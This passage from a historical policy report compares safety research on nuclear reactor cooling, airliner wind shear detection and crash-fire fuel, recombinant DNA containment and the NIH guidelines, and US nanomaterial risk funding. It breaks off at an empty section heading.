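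The safety research thus led to a less strict rule, or at least to less conservative calculations behind it. The designers who complained in 1975 that the rule was too conservative had been largely right about the temperatures. That does not vindicate the decision to build first, because when utilities committed tens of billions of dollars to these plants, neither they nor the AEC had the data to predict how the experiments would turn out. A bad result would have forced the government to choose between protecting the plants and protecting the people living near them.

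The limits stayed at 2,200°F and 17 percent, and the NRC was still relying on them more than thirty years later. They came from tests on new cladding. Utilities have since moved to different alloys and now leave fuel in the reactor for longer, which weakens the metal before any accident begins. Hache and Chung warned in 2001 that nobody understood well how such fuel would behave in a loss-of-coolant accident. By then, the United States no longer had the means to find out domestically. World Nuclear News' *US restores loss of coolant safety testing capability* reported that the Idaho laboratory eventually drained the water from around a fuel sample in a test reactor, the country's first experiment of that kind in more than 35 years.

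## Aircraft: wind shear and fire research

The US Congress set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in 1915 to work on the practical problems of flight at public expense. At its Langley laboratory in Virginia, the committee's engineers tested wing shapes and engine housings in wind tunnels and, outside wartime, published most of the results for any manufacturer to use. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) took over the laboratory in 1958 and continued to publish results. The government pays for research that rival manufacturers all need, the manufacturers design the products, and a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides what an airliner must carry. Much of the research has aimed to make aircraft fly faster or burn less fuel. In the 1980s, NASA and the FAA also ran two programmes purely for safety, one on wind shear and one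 on fires after a crash. Jet airliners had been in service for decades by then, so both programmes were trying to make safer a technology that millions of people already used.

### How a microburst brings down an aircraft

Wind shear is a sudden change in the speed or direction of the wind. It is mostly harmless at cruising height, because the aircraft has speed and altitude to spare. Deadly wind shear usually comes from a microburst, a violent downburst that forms when rain or ice evaporates in a column of air and cools it. The cold air is denser than the air around it, so it falls and then spreads out in every direction near the ground. A microburst is usually less than 2.5 miles wide and lasts only a few minutes.

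An aircraft that flies through a microburst while landing first meets a headwind. This increases the airflow over the wings, so the aircraft rises above its intended path and the pilot reduces power to bring it back down. The aircraft then meets the downdraft and, on the far side, a tailwind, which reduces its airspeed while the engines are turning slowly. Jet engines need several seconds to return to full power.

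Delta Air Lines Flight 191 met this sequence on 2 August 1985 as it approached Dallas/Fort Worth airport in Texas with 163 people on board. NASA (2023), in a history of its Boeing 737 research aircraft, reports that a 26-knot headwind switched to a 46-knot tailwind, and the airliner lost 72 knots of airspeed at about 800 feet. The captain warned the first officer, "You're gonna lose it all of a sudden, there it is." Eight seconds later the cockpit microphone picked up the engines at high speed, and 23 seconds after that the aircraft was on the ground, more than a mile short of the runway. It hit a car on a highway, then two water tanks.

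The crash killed 137 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, counted 135 in *Delta Air Lines, Inc., Lockheed L-1011-385-1, N726DA* (1986), because two of the injured died after the 30-day limit in its definition of a fatality. The board blamed the crew's decision to fly into a storm cloud in which they had seen lightning, the lack of training in escaping wind shear, and the lack of any immediate warning. The airport's wind sensors raised the alarm several minutes after the crash.

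Wind shear had played a part in at least 26 US airline accidents since 1964, which killed more than 500 people. Researchers had identified the microburst after a crash in New York in 1975, although other meteorologists at first doubted the theory, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In 1979 the FAA raised the idea of requiring onboard detectors, but hardly any suitable technology existed. A field study near Denver in the summer of 1982 found that some microbursts were too strong for any airliner to survive close to the ground. That summer, a Pan American jet crashed in wind shear at New Orleans, killing 153 people.

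### Turning the wind into one number

Roland Bowles of NASA's Langley laboratory and George Hay of the FAA had been planning a research programme for six months when Flight 191 crashed, and the crash led to its funding. A congressman who visited Langley two weeks later asked what a solution would cost and was given an improvised estimate of several million dollars. The FAA, like the nuclear regulator, could fund its own research, and it signed an agreement with NASA in July 1986. The two agencies wanted a sensor that could detect a microburst ahead of the aircraft, but they acknowledged in the agreement that nobody could be sure one was possible.

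They first needed a way to say how dangerous a given wind was. Bowles's answer was the F-factor, which Proctor, Hinton and Bowles (2000), in *A Windshear Hazard Index*, derive from the aircraft's energy. An aircraft stores energy as height and as speed, and a pilot can trade one for the other. The engines add energy when their thrust exceeds the drag of the air. A changing wind can take it away, and the F-factor measures how fast, on the same scale as the engines' thrust:

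*F* = (1/*g*) × (d*U*/d*t*) − *w*/*V*

Here d*U*/d*t* is the rate at which the tailwind grows (a fading headwind counts as a growing tailwind), *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *w* is the vertical speed of the air (negative when sinking), and *V* is the airspeed. An aircraft can hold both its height and its speed only if its excess thrust (thrust minus drag) divided by its weight is at least *F*.

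Suppose an airliner is flying at 70 metres per second. Over 15 seconds, a headwind of 10 metres per second turns into an equally strong tailwind, while the air sinks at 5 metres per second. The wind changes by 20/15 = 1.33 metres per second each second, so *F* = 1.33/9.8 + 5/70 = 0.14 + 0.07 = 0.21. A fully loaded twin-engine jet at full power may have an excess thrust of 0.17. That is 0.04 too little, so the jet must either sink at about 0.04 × 70 = 3 metres per second or lose speed. On approach, the shortfall is much larger for the first few seconds because the engines are throttled back. Excess thrust is then about −0.05, which makes the shortfall 0.26. Until the engines respond, the aircraft loses energy equivalent to 18 metres of height every second, or 90 metres in five seconds.

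Because very short gusts only shake an aircraft, the researchers averaged *F* over a kilometre, which takes an airliner about 15 seconds to cross at low altitude. The FAA adopted that average for certifying detectors. The agency treats anything above 0.1 as hazardous and requires an alert at 0.13. About half of a sample of 251 microbursts fell below 0.1, so pilots would have learned to ignore a device that sounded for every microburst. In microbursts that had caused accidents, *F* ranged from about 0.2 to 0.36.

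Researchers also used the number to compare ways of escaping. *Airborne Systems Technology Application to the Windshear Threat* (Arbuckle, Lewis and Hinton, 1996) describes simulator trials of three recovery techniques. The choice of technique changed the average recovery height by only about 20 feet, while starting the recovery five seconds sooner changed it by almost 300 feet. Earlier warning therefore helped far more than better flying after the aircraft had entered the microburst, and it required a forward-looking sensor.

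### Flying into storms

NASA tested three kinds of sensor on its Boeing 737.

| Sensor | What it detects ahead | Who built the test version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Movement of raindrops | NASA, from a modified Rockwell Collins weather radar | Worked in wet and dry microbursts, with up to 60 seconds' warning |
| Lidar (a laser) | Movement of dust and other fine particles | Lockheed | Worked in Denver's dry air; gave no alerts in Florida's rain |
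| Infrared | Temperature of the air | Turbulence Prediction Systems, a small Colorado company | No dependable link between temperature and danger |

The radar had two weaknesses. An aircraft coming in to land points its radar partly at the ground, so echoes from buildings and moving cars obscure those from the rain. NASA's engineers recorded such echoes around several airports, built a computer model of them, and used it to design filters. Radar also measures only movement towards or away from the aircraft, so it misses the downdraft. The engineers estimated the downdraft from the outflow, since air that spreads along the ground must have come from above.

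In the summers of 1991 and 1992, the crew deliberately flew into microbursts near Orlando and Denver, guided to each storm by weather researchers with ground radar. The crew entered at 210 knots, far above normal landing speed, stayed at least 750 feet up, and planned to avoid any microburst with an *F* above 0.15. Instruments on the 737 measured the wind shear in flight, and researchers compared the measurements with each sensor's prediction. *Design and Conduct of a Windshear Detection Flight Experiment* (Lewis, Yenni and colleagues, 1992) explains that a match would show both that the sensor was accurate and that microbursts change slowly enough for a warning to still be true 30 to 60 seconds later.

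The aircraft made more than 75 passes through microbursts and strong gust fronts without a safety incident. For 47 microbursts, the radar's predictions had a 92 percent correlation with the measured values. The strongest shear the crew encountered had an *F* of 0.17, below the range of the fatal accidents, so the evidence for the radar's performance in the worst storms still depended on simulation.

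### The FAA's rule and the companies' radars

The FAA required wind shear equipment before NASA had these results. Its rule of September 1988, *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment and Training Requirements*, gave airlines until January 1991 to train their pilots and to fit jets with a reactive system, which detects wind shear once the aircraft is in it and guides the pilot out. Airlines could spread the work on older aircraft over two more years. Boeing and the Sperry Corporation were already developing such systems by 1986.

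Several airlines and manufacturers objected that refitting old aircraft was expensive and that money spent on reactive systems might delay the forward-looking ones that could keep aircraft out of microbursts. The FAA replied that forward-looking systems were at least ten years away and that accidents had continued even after many airlines began training. It put the cost of the rule at $246.5 million in present value, against $451.8 million in expected accident losses. The rule would therefore pay for itself if it prevented 55 percent of those losses, but the FAA could not estimate what share it would prevent.

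The ten-year forecast was too pessimistic, but requiring existing systems was a reasonable decision after two large crashes in three years. The airlines' worry about timing was also reasonable, because an airline that had just fitted its whole fleet with reactive systems would have had little interest in buying something better. The FAA partly dealt with this by giving American, Continental and Northwest two extra years to explore forward-looking systems. The rule now accepts either kind of system.

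NASA gave its computer models to any company that wanted them, and joined the FAA in running five conferences for manufacturers between 1987 and 1993. Westinghouse, AlliedSignal and Rockwell Collins developed their own radars, in almost weekly contact with Langley. Westinghouse flew its prototype through more than 80 microbursts in three days. Less than a year after NASA finished its work, all three companies had radars almost ready for certification. The FAA certified the first, AlliedSignal's, in 1994, and on 30 November that year Continental Flight 1637 became the first commercial flight with a forward-looking system, according to NASA (1998).

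The FAA's rule probably contributed as much to this speed as the research did, because it forced airlines to buy some kind of detector. NASA used the same 737 to develop a display that helps pilots decide whether to abandon a take-off. Pilots liked it, but no rule required it, and most manufacturers and airlines did not adopt it.

### Crashing a Boeing 720

Passengers often survived the impact of a crash but died in the fire that followed. Quartz's *NASA made airliners safer by blowing one up in 1984* describes one proposed solution, anti-misting kerosene. When a fuel tank tears open at speed, the fuel sprays out as a fine mist that almost any spark can light. The additive FM-9 kept the fuel from misting. It did well in ground tests, and the FAA was considering requiring it in all airline fuel, according to FighterSweep (2016).

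Congress approved a full-scale test in 1980, and preparing it took more than four years. According to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), NASA worked out how to fly an empty Boeing 720 by remote control, the FAA prepared the fuel, and General Electric fitted each engine with a degrader, which broke down the additive so that the engine could burn the fuel. They planned a crash that passengers could survive, in which the aircraft would slide on its belly into steel cutters that would open the fuel tanks in its wings. The aircraft also carried dummies, new seats, fire-resistant cabin materials and flight recorders.

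On 1 December 1984 the aircraft came down on a dry lakebed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, slightly off course and with its left wing low. The wing dug into the ground before the aircraft reached the cutters. One cutter then sliced into an engine, which was hot enough to ignite the fuel. A fireball engulfed the aircraft, and crews took more than an hour to put the fire out.

NASA's *Full-Scale Transport controlled Impact Demonstration* lists how the test differed from the plan. The ignition sources were hotter than expected, and the right wing lost its fuel in bulk. Fuel got into the lower fuselage, and air flowed over the aircraft in patterns nobody had tested with this fuel. Much of the spilled fuel had already passed through a degrader, which had removed its protection. The FAA abandoned the fuel after the test, according to the caption of a NASA film on Dailymotion.

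A failure like this can save a great deal of money. Suppose, with invented figures, that requiring the fuel would cost $100 million a year and prevent $150 million a year in losses if it worked, but nothing if it did not. If experts put the chance that it works at 70 percent, requiring it untested has an expected gain of 0.7 × 150 − 100 = $5 million a year. A perfectly reliable test would let the government require the fuel only if it worked, raising the expected gain to 0.7 × (150 − 100) = $35 million a year. The test is therefore worth $30 million a year, because it removes the 30 percent chance of spending $100 million a year on a fuel that does not work.

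A single crash is not a perfectly reliable test, however. Air Facts Journal's *Intentionally crashing a Boeing* (2016) calls the experiment "bold but ill-conceived". In the experiment's defence, real crashes do not follow a plan either, and a fuel that helps only when the wings open neatly is of little use. But the cutter that went through the engine was part of the test equipment, and few airliners would hit one in a real crash. The test showed that the fuel could fail in a severe crash, but not how often it would help in milder ones. The fire researchers had only one aircraft and could not repeat the test, whereas the wind shear team could fly into another storm the next day. The seats and dummies produced useful data on crash forces regardless of how the fuel behaved.

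### Why wind shear crashes became rare

NASA credits the combination of airborne systems, better ground radar and improved pilot training with virtually eliminating wind shear accidents among US airliners. On 2 July 1994, five months before Continental's first flight with the new radar, a USAir jet flew into a microburst at Charlotte, North Carolina, and 37 people died. The jet's reactive wind shear system gave no alert. Proctor and colleagues reconstructed the storm, found an *F* of about 0.3, and calculated that NASA's radar would have given more than 30 seconds' warning.

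That is unlikely to be luck. UCAR's *Joint Airport Weather Studies Project (JAWS Historical)* lists four fatal wind shear crashes of US airliners between 1972 and 1986. At that rate, there would have been about five more in twenty years.

It is much harder to say which measure deserves the credit. Electronic Design's *Making The Skies Safer* claims that detection technology contributed significantly only once it was on board aircraft. But on 11 July 1988, before any airliner had forward-looking radar, four successive United Airlines flights encountered microbursts on approach to Denver, and all four crews abandoned the landing and escaped. The Flight Safety Foundation presents this as an early benefit of training and ground radar. Compulsory training took effect in 1991, the FAA planned to start installing new ground radars near 45 airports in late 1992, and airborne radar followed in 1994.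 These measures came too close together for the accident record to separate their effects. The simulator trials are better evidence that early warning helps, whether it comes from the aircraft's own radar or from the ground.

Better engines explain little of the change. The large, efficient engines on modern airliners take longer to reach full power, which makes a surprise encounter with wind shear more dangerous. But twin-engine jets generally have more excess thrust than the older four-engine ones, so the change in the fleet probably helped somewhat. Accident investigation contributed by aiding the research. Investigators' work on the 1975 crash led to the discovery of the microburst, and Flight 191's data recorder gave NASA data from a real accident to test its methods on.

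This research helped to remove one leading cause of airline deaths, but it was only one of the reasons flying became safer. Engine failures, collisions with mountains and crew errors in good weather became rarer for other reasons, and the anti-misting fuel never went into service.

Earlier research might not have saved the first victims, because nobody knew what to look for until jets began to crash in microbursts. This supports the objection that the hazards of an unused technology are hard to study. The delay from 1975 to 1986 is harder to excuse, because researchers had already described the hazard, but NASA and the FAA had no joint programme to detect it from the air until two more airliners had crashed. By the time the FAA wrote its rule, about 3,800 jets needed the equipment.

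## Recombinant DNA: risk experiments during a period of restriction

Biologists found easy ways to make recombinant DNA in 1972 and 1973, and some of them soon asked whether it could cause disease, although nobody had fallen ill. Researchers paused some of their own work, accepted strict rules for resuming it, and tested how dangerous it was while those rules were in force. The decisive safety experiments on reactors and airliners came when the public was already exposed.

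The technique depends on enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Bacteria carry small rings of DNA, called plasmids, apart from their chromosome. A researcher can cut open a plasmid, splice in a gene from a toad or a human, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene each time it divides. If it also makes the protein that the gene encodes, a vat of such bacteria can produce a human protein such as insulin.

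The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some plasmids can move from one bacterium to another. If a technician swallowed a few bacteria carrying a toxin gene or the genes of a tumour virus, they might settle in the technician's gut and spread to other people, or pass the plasmid to hardier bacteria already in the gut.

### The moratorium of 1974

Concern about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, described the plan at a summer course, and an instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the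 hybrid into *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during most of the controversy.

Two years later, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire heard that colleagues had used EcoRI to join two plasmids and put the result into *E. coli*. Edward Ziff was one of two scientists who asked the organisers to discuss the hazards. The Spectator (1973) reported one fear, that a harmless bacterium living in people might become able to cause cancer, and added that Ziff stressed that the risks were hypothetical. The conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

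In a letter published in July 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Berg's committee had no power to enforce the pause, which supporters of slowing AI development still cite as a precedent.

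### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with NIH paying most of the cost. Many had come to biology from chemistry or physics and had little training in handling germs. In some laboratories, people still drew up cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged tube. When one panel proposed detailed restrictions, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had too little experience.

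Anderson and another British researcher, William Smith, presented experimental evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb their findings.

They also faced a circular problem, because the experiments they considered most dangerous were the ones that could show whether the danger was real. *Trust in Science* describes this as a difficulty for anyone who calls for a precautionary ban and then wants to study the risk. The conference's solution was containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives its two principles: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and they should match its strength as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted biological containment,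 which meant using bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory.

Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and in June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest a level of physical and of biological containment. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, described the levels in 1981:

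| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Good laboratory practice, trained staff, decontaminated waste |
| P2 | Warning signs, no public access, a steriliser in the building |
| P3 | Air pressure kept below that outside, safety cabinets |
| P4 | Air locks, decontaminated air, sealed glove boxes, a shower room |
| HV1 | K-12 or another weakened microbe |
| HV2 | A specially engineered strain, sensitive to ultraviolet light and detergents |
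| HV3 | No organism had yet qualified |

Few laboratories had P4 facilities. The guidelines often let researchers use a weaker bacterium instead of a more secure laboratory, so the whole field had a reason to want weaker bacteria.

### A strain designed to die

Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, responded to Berg's letter with a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. He then spent much of the next two years building a safer *E. coli*, later known as χ1776 (chi 1776). His patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, records how he did it, including the failures.

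The main idea was to make the bacterium depend on an outside supply of diaminopimelic acid (DAP), which *E. coli* needs to build its cell wall and normally makes for itself. Without that supply, the modified bacterium keeps growing until its wall gives way and it bursts.

The first version did not work. It grew in broth without added DAP, survived passage through a rat's intestine and readily accepted plasmids from other bacteria. Curtiss suspected that the mutation was unstable, so he deleted another gene needed to make DAP. The new strain could not mutate back, but it still survived without DAP. Once a further deletion stopped it from producing colanic acid, a slimy coating, it died without DAP. That deletion also made the strain very sensitive to ultraviolet light, but it still survived in rats.

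Later changes made the strain sensitive to bile, which the gut uses to digest fat, and dependent on an outside supply of thymine or thymidine to make DNA. Curtiss also made it resistant to nalidixic acid, an antibiotic that kills most other gut bacteria, so that any survivors would be easy to find in a rat's droppings.

In the feeding tests, rats that had swallowed an ordinary K-12 strain excreted between a million and 100 million of the bacteria per tenth of a gram of faeces during the first day or two. χ1776 did not survive passage through the gut, and neither did several mutants that had regained some of its lost abilities. Bile salts at a concentration of 0.15 percent killed χ1776 rapidly, while ordinary K-12 grew normally at five times that concentration. Other researchers later gave χ1776 to germ-free rodents, which have no native bacteria to compete with it, and it could not colonise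 them either.

The strain had weaknesses. It died slowly in plain water, because lack of DAP bursts only growing bacteria. It also accepted some plasmids about as readily as its ancestors did, and with certain plasmids it could pass genes on normally. Curtiss argued that this would rarely matter outside the laboratory. At the density of *E. coli* in the gut, transfers fell about 10,000-fold, and only about a tenth of potential donors carried a suitable plasmid. Together, these factors make a transfer roughly 100,000 times rarer than in the most favourable tests, even before counting how quickly χ1776 dies. This estimate is reasonable, but it assumes that nothing unusual in a person's gut favours the transfer.

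### Whether K-12 could live in people

Most researchers preferred ordinary K-12, which was easier to grow. It came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it had lost much of what a wild strain needs to live in a gut. In June 1977 NIH sponsored a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease reviewed the evidence. British volunteers had swallowed large doses of K-12, which disappeared within days. Researchers had also tried to make K-12 cause disease by adding genes from dysentery bacteria, and had failed.

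Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting, wrote to Fredrickson in July that the participants agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. The main reason is that a bacterium needs many traits at once to cause an epidemic. It has to survive stomach acid, attach to the gut, compete with the bacteria there, harm its host and reach the next person. K-12 lacks most of these traits, and adding one gene would not supply them all. *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, in the Harvard Crimson, had made a similar argument in February, pointing out that only a tiny fraction of bacterial species cause disease.

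The signatories of the 1974 letter had imagined researchers using many different strains, including some that could live in people. They had not foreseen that almost everyone would settle on K-12. By the autumn of 1977, some signatories considered the danger much smaller than they had thought.

The Falmouth meeting left partly open the harder question of whether K-12, even if it disappeared from the gut within days, could first pass a plasmid to bacteria that live there permanently. The evidence indicated that such a transfer was unlikely, but this evidence was weaker than the evidence about epidemics.

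### Mice and polyoma virus

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. With Mark Israel, Hardy Chan and others, they put the complete DNA of polyoma virus into K-12 bacteria and looked for infection in mice. Polyoma infects mice at very low doses and causes tumours in rodents, but is not known to harm people. Infected mice produce antibodies, so a blood test can reveal an infection even if the animal looks healthy. These properties made polyoma a good test of whether bacteria could deliver a working virus into an animal.

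The guidelines required the team to work in a P4 laboratory, so it used one at Fort Detrick in Maryland. A local resident sued to stop the experiment, but a federal court refused in *Mack v. Califano* (1978). The team published its main results in *Science* in March 1979.

| What the mice received | Result |
|---|---|
| Polyoma virus, or its DNA alone, by injection | Infection |
| Live bacteria carrying the viral DNA, by mouth or injection | No infection |
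| Purified plasmids with one copy of the viral DNA | No infection |
| The same viral DNA after an enzyme cut it out of the plasmid | Infection |
| DNA from a bacterial virus carrying two copies end to end, by injection | Infection, but much less readily than with polyoma itself |

As an important control, researchers cut the viral DNA out of the plasmid. It became infectious again, so the bacteria had not damaged it while copying it. The DNA was harmless in the plasmid because polyoma's genes form a closed ring, which researchers must cut open to insert into a plasmid. If the plasmid contains two copies end to end, a mouse cell can sometimes recombine the DNA and release a complete ring.

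A negative result in mice can only set an upper limit on the risk, but high doses let a small experiment set a low limit for accidental exposures. Suppose, with invented figures, that none of 100 mice becomes infected. An infection rate of 3 percent would still produce that result about one time in twenty, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If each mouse received a billion bacteria and a careless technician might swallow a thousand, the technician's dose would be a million times smaller. If risk is proportional to dose, the technician's risk would be at most about 3 in 100 million.

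### How NIH relaxed the rules

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists the revisions.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH reissued the guidelines in a less restrictive form, with a procedure for changing them |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; often only a local committee had to know |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other hosts, and less notification |
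| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Guidelines still compulsory for institutions with NIH funds; prior review for certain experiments |

About 80 percent of experiments used E. coli K-12, so the 1981 exemption covered most experiments in the field. Even before the exemption, the Office of Technology Assessment found that researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and that about 97 percent no longer needed federal registration or review.

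From December 1978, NIH published each proposed change to its rules at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director made the final decision. Because NIH could decide on each change separately, it could relax the rules first for the strain with the most evidence and leave the others for later.

### Evidence or pressure?

Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the controversy in the United States and Britain was settled by social interests, including those of governments, multinational companies, genetic engineering firms and scientists, rather than by the resolution of technical problems. Scientists had a stake because some bills in Congress would have required laboratories to be licensed or stopped the research until someone had assessed the risk. Four congressional committees held hearings in 1977. Curtiss, once among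 the most cautious scientists, now considered K-12 experiments harmless and wrote to criticise the definitions in the bills. None of the bills reached a vote of either full chamber. Industry had become involved earlier, and Wright cites a *Washington Post* headline from November 1976 about drug companies seeking to change the rules.

The dates give some support to critics who say that scientists had largely made up their minds before the experiments, which then confirmed what they already believed. NIH's advisory committee was already discussing revisions in May 1977, a month before Falmouth. The polyoma papers appeared three months after the first relaxation, and NIH did not propose its formal plan for a risk-assessment programme until April 1979.

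Critics also object that the research tested a narrow set of hazards. Participants at Falmouth concentrated on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and the polyoma team tested one virus. Neither group established what would happen if bacteria in a person's gut began to produce a hormone. Opponents raised this danger in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) and suggested collecting more insulin from slaughtered pigs instead of making it in bacteria. The K-12 results also gave little information about other hosts or about industrial vats holding thousands of litres. The infections from doubled viral DNA gave critics a further argument, because they showed that recombinant DNA could start an infection under some conditions.

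Defenders reply that nobody can test every gene in every bacterium, so researchers should choose cases in which harm would be easy to detect. A strain that disappears from the gut within days cannot keep producing insulin there. The polyoma infections required an injection of unusually arranged DNA, and natural polyoma virus was far more infectious. Defenders can also cite the evidence on K-12 that Anderson and Smith presented in 1975, before the guidelines existed. Scientists who changed their minds in 1977 may have been responding late to that evidence.

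For K-12, the defenders have the better case. The findings were directly relevant, came from several kinds of experiment and agreed with one another. They do much less to justify the lower containment for other hosts in November 1980, which also had to rest on general experience and confidence. Pressure probably also affected how quickly the rules were relaxed. The 1981 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the local safety committees, and no major new experiment prompted it. But the advisory committee did not give scientists everything they wanted. In 1981 the prominent biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the committee voted 17 to 3 the next February for a version that kept them compulsory.

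NIH, like the old Atomic Energy Commission, promoted the field it policed. It partly addressed this conflict in December 1978 by adding 14 members to the advisory committee, including six who were not biologists. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported the Office of Technology Assessment's conclusion in 1981 that early fears of accidentally releasing dangerous new microbes had been largely ill-founded, although the techniques carried some risk.

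### Companies outside the rules

The guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH money for recombinant DNA research. NIH could suspend or end an institution's funding if one of its scientists broke the guidelines. This was a serious threat to universities but did not affect companies without grants. Other federal agencies adopted the rules for the work they funded. A 1980 Senate bill would have required everyone else to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it.

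Johnson reports that most companies complied voluntarily. NIH set up a parallel system in which companies could register projects and have a local committee approve them. To protect trade secrets, a company could ask, before formally submitting documents, whether officials would have to release them, and the advisory committee considered confidential applications in closed session. Experiments with more than 10 litres of culture, the usual step towards production, needed NIH's approval, and NIH decided whether the company had shown that the DNA contained no harmful sequences.

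Companies had good reasons to cooperate. An accident or a public refusal could have revived the bills in Congress, and several states and towns had passed rules of their own. But the system was voluntary and let companies keep much of their work secret, so the public could not know how well they followed it. The system looks successful partly because the hazard turned out to be small, and it was never tested by a company with a profitable product and worrying test results.

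### Why the question could be answered quickly

About four years passed between Asilomar and the polyoma results, compared with fifteen between the plan for the LOFT test reactor and its first nuclear accident experiment. Much of the difference arose because researchers could study the recombinant DNA hazard with bacteria, rats and mice, at doses far above anything an accident would deliver, and could repeat a doubtful test within weeks. P4 laboratories were expensive, but the experiments inside them cost very little compared with building a reactor.

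NIH also funded so much of the field that it could impose one set of rules on most laboratories, support the safety research and change the rules when results arrived. Most laboratories used the same strain, K-12, so a finding about it applied to most of the work under way. If every group had used a different organism, the field would have needed many safety research programmes.

These advantages were weaker outside the laboratory. The guidelines had prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms, and researchers could not use tests showing that K-12 dies in the gut to predict how a microbe designed to live on crops would spread through a field. By 1985 almost all laboratory experiments were exempt from the guidelines, but according to the National Academies, participants at a conference still spent much of their time on environmental release and human gene therapy. The subject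 they discussed most was how the government should regulate the products.

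## Nanomaterials: what counted as safety research

Nanotechnology has no standard material to test, unlike recombinant DNA research, which had the K-12 strain of E. coli. The term covers almost any engineering of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick). Its products include silver particles that kill bacteria in clothing, particles that carry drugs into cells, and carbon nanotubes, which are very strong and conduct electricity. The US government promised early on to study the risks of these materials while it promoted them, and it published figures for what it spent. Officials and outside scientists then disagreed about how much of this spending was closely related to risk. For 2006, the highest count was about five times the lowest.

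### Why size matters

Regulators usually judge a substance by its chemical make-up and the weight of the dose. Andrew Maynard explained in *Nanotechnology* (2006) that this is not enough for nanomaterials. He had coordinated nanotechnology safety research at a federal institute before becoming chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research group.

Part of the reason is that smaller particles have more surface per gram, and reactions with living tissue happen at the surface. A particle 20 nanometres across has a millionth of the volume of one 2 micrometres across, so a gram contains a million times as many particles, with 100 times the total surface. If harm depends on surface area or on the number of particles, a safety limit in milligrams could be far too lax. British experts had forecast that the world would make 58,000 tonnes of engineered nanomaterials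 a year in the 2010s. Maynard calculated that this might have the impact of 5 million to 50 billion tonnes of conventional material, a wide range that mainly reflects how little was known.

Very small particles can also reach places that larger ones cannot. Some can enter cells, and there was evidence that some pass from the lungs into the blood. In one experiment, rats died 30 minutes after exposure to an amount of nanosized particles that would have been a safe daily dose in ordinary form. No company planned to sell those particles, and the researchers had not set out to study nanotechnology.

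The harm a material can do depends on its shape as well as its composition. Maynard (2008) illustrated this in testimony to Congress, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, by comparing a skillet with a kitchen knife. Both are mostly iron, but they can hurt people in different ways because of their shapes. That difference is easy to see, but a nanoparticle's shape is visible only under an advanced microscope, and a jar of nanosized titanium dioxide looks like any other white powder. Maynard expected most nanotechnology products to be relatively safe, but regulators could not tell from existing toxicity data which ones were not.

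### The initiative and its safety budget

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) began in 2001 to coordinate federal research and speed up its commercial use. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2003, and its 2004 plan committed it to "responsible development", with research on environmental, health and safety risks as a priority. But the NNI has no research money of its own. Each agency chooses and pays for its own projects, and the NNI adds up the spending they report. A working group on health and environmental risks can encourage agencies to cooperate but cannot tell them what to study.

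The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compiled the early totals in *Nanotechnology* (2008) and a 2012 follow-up. The later totals come from the latest published budget, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Reported spending ($ million) | Share of all NNI research |
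|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 3% |
| 2010 | 90 | 5% |
| 2024 | 53.9* | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1* | 2.3% |
| 2026 (President's request) | 15.5* | 1.1% |

*\*"Responsible development", a wider category than safety research alone.*

The 2026 request would cut total funding for nanotechnology research by about 36 percent from its 2024 level, and funding for responsible development by 71 percent. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies dangers to workers, spends all its nanotechnology money on responsible development. That funding would fall from $10.5 million to zero. Congress makes the final decision.

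### Four totals for one year

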